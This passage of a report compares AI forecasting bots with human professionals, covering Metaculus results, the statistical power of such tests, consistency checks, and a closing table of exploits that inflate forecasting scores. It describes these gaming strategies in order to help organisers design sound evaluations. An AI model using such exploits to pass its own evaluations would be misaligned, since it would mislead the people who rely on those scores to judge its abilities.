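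Good human forecasters tend to stay good. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters kept their lead from one year to the next, although working in elite teams may have helped them. *An IRT forecasting model* estimated individual forecasters' skill from the project's first three years, and these estimates predicted their Brier scores in the fourth year better than the alternatives in the paper did.

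Some of this persistence may come from effort. The same estimates also predicted how active people would be in the fourth year, and someone who keeps updating forecasts will probably keep scoring well. This hardly matters to a client deciding whom to hire, but it matters more when comparing people with AI, because a bot can update as often as its developer is willing to pay for.

Persistence is harder to test in AI systems because developers replace them so often. An organiser can keep running an old version, but its training data will become out of date. Testing the developer instead of the system avoids that problem, although a developer's next system may be much better or worse than its last.

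### Bots against professionals on the same questions

Metaculus's comparison of bots with professional forecasters avoids several of the exploits described in earlier sections. Both groups answer the same questions and receive spot scores, the human forecasts are hidden, and the bot team is chosen based on other questions. The table combines the seasons in Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* with Wilson's figure for the summer. A negative score means the professionals did better.

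| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The summer interval is calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. Under the peer score's formula, a 20-point gap means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability 22% higher than the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%. A 1.25-point gap corresponds to 50.6% instead of 50%.

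The bots appeared to get worse between late 2024 and mid-2025, but this could easily have been noise. Metaculus points out that their true score might have been −15 in all four seasons, since that value lies within every season's interval. The later improvement is much clearer, as the bots gained 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, with a margin of error of about 9.

The change from −1.25 to −0.26 is not evidence of further progress. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.784 for it, and the summer result is less precise than the spring one. If the true gap was the same in both seasons, the combined estimate puts the professionals ahead by about 1.0 point, plus or minus 3.1. This rules out a gap anything like the 20 points of 2025, but not a small lead for either side.

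Easier questions could also have narrowed the gap. The results varied much less from question to question in spring 2026 (a standard deviation of about 18 points) than in the second quarter of 2025 (42 points). The bots may have become better at matching the professionals' judgment, or more of the questions may have had answers that were obvious to everyone. Metaculus could check by scoring an unchanged older model, such as GPT-4o, against the professionals every season. If that model also moved much closer to them, the questions probably became easier.

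The result also depends on how Metaculus forms the bot team. In summer 2026, the team of ten came within 0.26 points of the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Individual bots also did worse than the best team. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot on the shared questions. This is reasonable evidence that individual professionals were still ahead, since the top bot, as the best of 173, had an advantage from luck. By summer, professionals held the top four places and six of the top ten.

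### Counting wins instead of averaging scores

In spring 2026, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The professionals would therefore have clearly won on a count of wins, but the average score showed no significant difference. The bots won less often, but many of their wins were by larger margins.

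The average score is the better measure because a forecaster can easily win more questions without knowing more. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and a rival honestly answers 10%. A forecaster who answers 9% wins whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 90% of the time, and loses only 0.06 points on average. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes the opposite case, in which a forecaster who is rightly less confident than the crowd usually loses on a small set of questions but scores better in the long run.

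### How many questions a small gap needs

The spring comparison had a margin of error of 3.62 points on 99 questions. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to 1.25 points would take

99 × (3.62 / 1.25)² ≈ 830 questions.

With 830 questions, an observed gap of 1.25 points would be just large enough to distinguish from zero. If the true gap were 1.25 points, the observed gap would be smaller than that about half the time, and the test would fail to detect it. The last column of the table shows how many questions a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

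| Gap in points | Questions needed for the margin to equal the gap | Questions needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52 | 106 |
| 2.5 | 208 | 424 |
| 1.25 | 830 | 1,700 |
| 0.26 | 19,000 | 39,000 |

At 99 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting 830 questions would take nearly three years, and collecting 1,700 would take almost six. The bots would have changed completely by then. These figures assume that the questions are independent and that the results vary as little as they did in spring. If the results varied as much as they did in mid-2025, the test would need about five times as many questions.

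Even a larger test may not clearly separate the leading entries. In spring, Metaculus compared 65 bots that used different models with the same prompt on about 300 questions. The leader, based on GPT-5.1, averaged 11.3 points, with an interval from 7.2 to 15.5. The bot in 12th place averaged 5.9, with an interval from 1.8 to 10.0. If their errors were independent, the difference would not be statistically significant.

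Developers usually work with far fewer questions. *Programming Prescience* (2026) draws on interviews with people who build forecasting bots. One builder tested on 17 questions and called the results "incredibly noisy", and another used 30 to 100 and also found them noisy. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 per question, as in Li and colleagues' Polymarket study, the margin of error on a Brier score would be about 0.10 for 17 questions and 0.04 for 100. Testing two versions of a bot on the same questions reduces the noise in the difference between their scores.

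### The Metaculus Cup

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The result is good evidence that the best AI systems can compete with strong human forecasters. But as Astral Codex Ten notes, the contest has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on who wins.

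de Neufville reproduces the standings from 20 August, before the contest ended. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, and the best human had 621. If their results varied by 18 points per question, as the team scores did in Metaculus's spring comparison, luck would produce a typical difference of about 130 points over 50 questions. A lead of 40 points therefore meant very little. Individual forecasters probably vary more than teams, which would make it mean even less.

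Two AI systems at the top are stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on what share of the contenders are AI systems. If all 40 contenders were equally good, AI systems would take both top places about 6% of the time if there were 10 of them, and about 24% of the time if there were 20.

Repeated success by the same bots is more informative, because a developer whose systems do well in several tests is less likely to have been lucky than one who wins a single test. Cassi and manticAI were fourth and fifth in the August standings, and both had finished in the top ten of FutureEval's spring tournament, which had different questions.

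The Cup also rewards answering most of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports where Metaculus's own bots ranked in three earlier Cups, both among all forecasters and among those who answered more than 75% of the questions.

| Cup | Place among all forecasters | Place among those who answered over 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
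| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The bot had the same rank among all forecasters as among the active ones every time, so everyone who finished ahead of it had answered more than 75% of the questions. In spring 2026, that rank put it in the top 3% of all forecasters but in the bottom half of the active ones. Reporting only the top 3% figure would compare a bot that answers every question with hundreds of people who answered a few and left.

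### Checking whether forecasts are consistent

Unlike the measures described so far, consistency checks don't need outcomes, so an organiser can use them on the day the forecasts arrive, even for events several years away. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a party will win an election and a 50% chance that it won't, at least one of the answers must be wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether such errors predict accuracy. They used ten types of check and measured each violation partly by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster's probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

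−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The measure is zero when p and q, the forecasts for two opposite outcomes, add up to 1. For forecasts of 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. For 89% and 1%, whose sum is also ten points away from 100%, it is 0.057, because the same error counts for more when a forecast is near certainty. By this measure, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on opposite outcomes for questions from forecasting platforms.

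The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate. Each range covers two ways of measuring inconsistency. The last column shows whether a forecaster who always answers 50% would pass each check, based on the check's definition.

| Check | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, questions from news articles | Does always answering 50% pass? |
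|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.71 | No |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 to 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.77 | No |
| P(A and B) is within its possible limits | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.71 | Yes |
| A question and its paraphrase get the same answer | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.24 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 to 0.67 | −0.36 to −0.13 | Yes |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.66 | No |

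A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten consistency checks. The three it fails all had correlations above 0.6 on the news questions, so an organiser who uses consistency checks should give those three more weight.

These correlations come from only 12 to 14 forecasters, built from eight language models. With 12 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 would have a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.8. Some of the correlation may also be due to better models doing better at most things. A model's error rate on a general knowledge exam had a correlation of 0.38 with its Brier score on the news questions and 0.55 on the platform questions. The combined consistency checks correlated more strongly with Brier scores than the exam did on both sets, but not always by much.

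A system can pass all ten checks without knowing anything about the world. It could give every basic event a 50% chance, treat unrelated events as independent, and calculate the other answers from those numbers. The chance of two such events both happening would be 25%, and the chance of at least one would be 75%. The answers would be perfectly consistent, but the system would score 0.25 on the basic questions, which is the score for answering 50% every time.

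Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a model's forecasts by adjusting its answers to related questions to make them more consistent. This made the model more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its Brier score.

A more recent experiment shows that consistency can be a very poor way to rank forecasters. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of correcting a GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers to 1,587 ForecastBench questions and related questions they had generated. The table gives the Brier scores, calculated from the percentage changes they report, and the change in one type of inconsistency, where answers that should add up to 100% don't.

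| Method | Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.152 | – |
| Move the answers to the nearest consistent set | 0.147 | −100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them | 0.158 | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the forecaster | 0.142 | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | 0.138 | −86% |

Lower Brier scores indicate more accurate forecasts. Two methods removed every measured inconsistency, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. The two most accurate methods both left some inconsistencies. Ranking the methods by consistency would therefore have put the least accurate one in joint first place.

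The trained model's advantage came largely from the written reasoning. Without that reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as the improvement from moving the answers to the nearest consistent set. The forecaster's reasoning on related questions apparently contained useful information that its original probabilities did not reflect.

Consistency checks are still useful for finding bad forecasts early, especially on questions about the distant future. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks based on 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Failing many of them shows, before the questions resolve, that a system's probabilities can't all be right. But a system may pass because it is good at arithmetic rather than forecasting.

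### Which exploits work against which measures

The table assumes that the organiser takes no precautions beyond those built into the measure.

| Measure | Copying a market price | Getting easier questions | Choosing the luckiest of many entries | Another cheap strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Brier score | Works | Works | Works | Skip questions near 50% |
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | Beats most entries | Mostly fails | Works | Choose questions with uncertain prices |
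| Sum of peer scores | Works if the price is good and rivals don't use it | Mostly fails | Works | Answer everything with forecasts near the middle of the field |
| Log-likelihood added to the price | Fails | Fails unless the price is also less accurate | Works especially well, because the measure is noisy | Answer only where the price looks wrong |
| Score against professionals with hidden forecasts | Works where a market covers the question | Fails, since both sides answer the same questions | Fails if the organiser chooses the bots on separate questions | Count wins instead of averaging scores |
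| Consistency checks | Works if the prices are consistent | Unknown | Mostly fails, since outcomes don't affect the result | Calculate every answer from invented probabilities |
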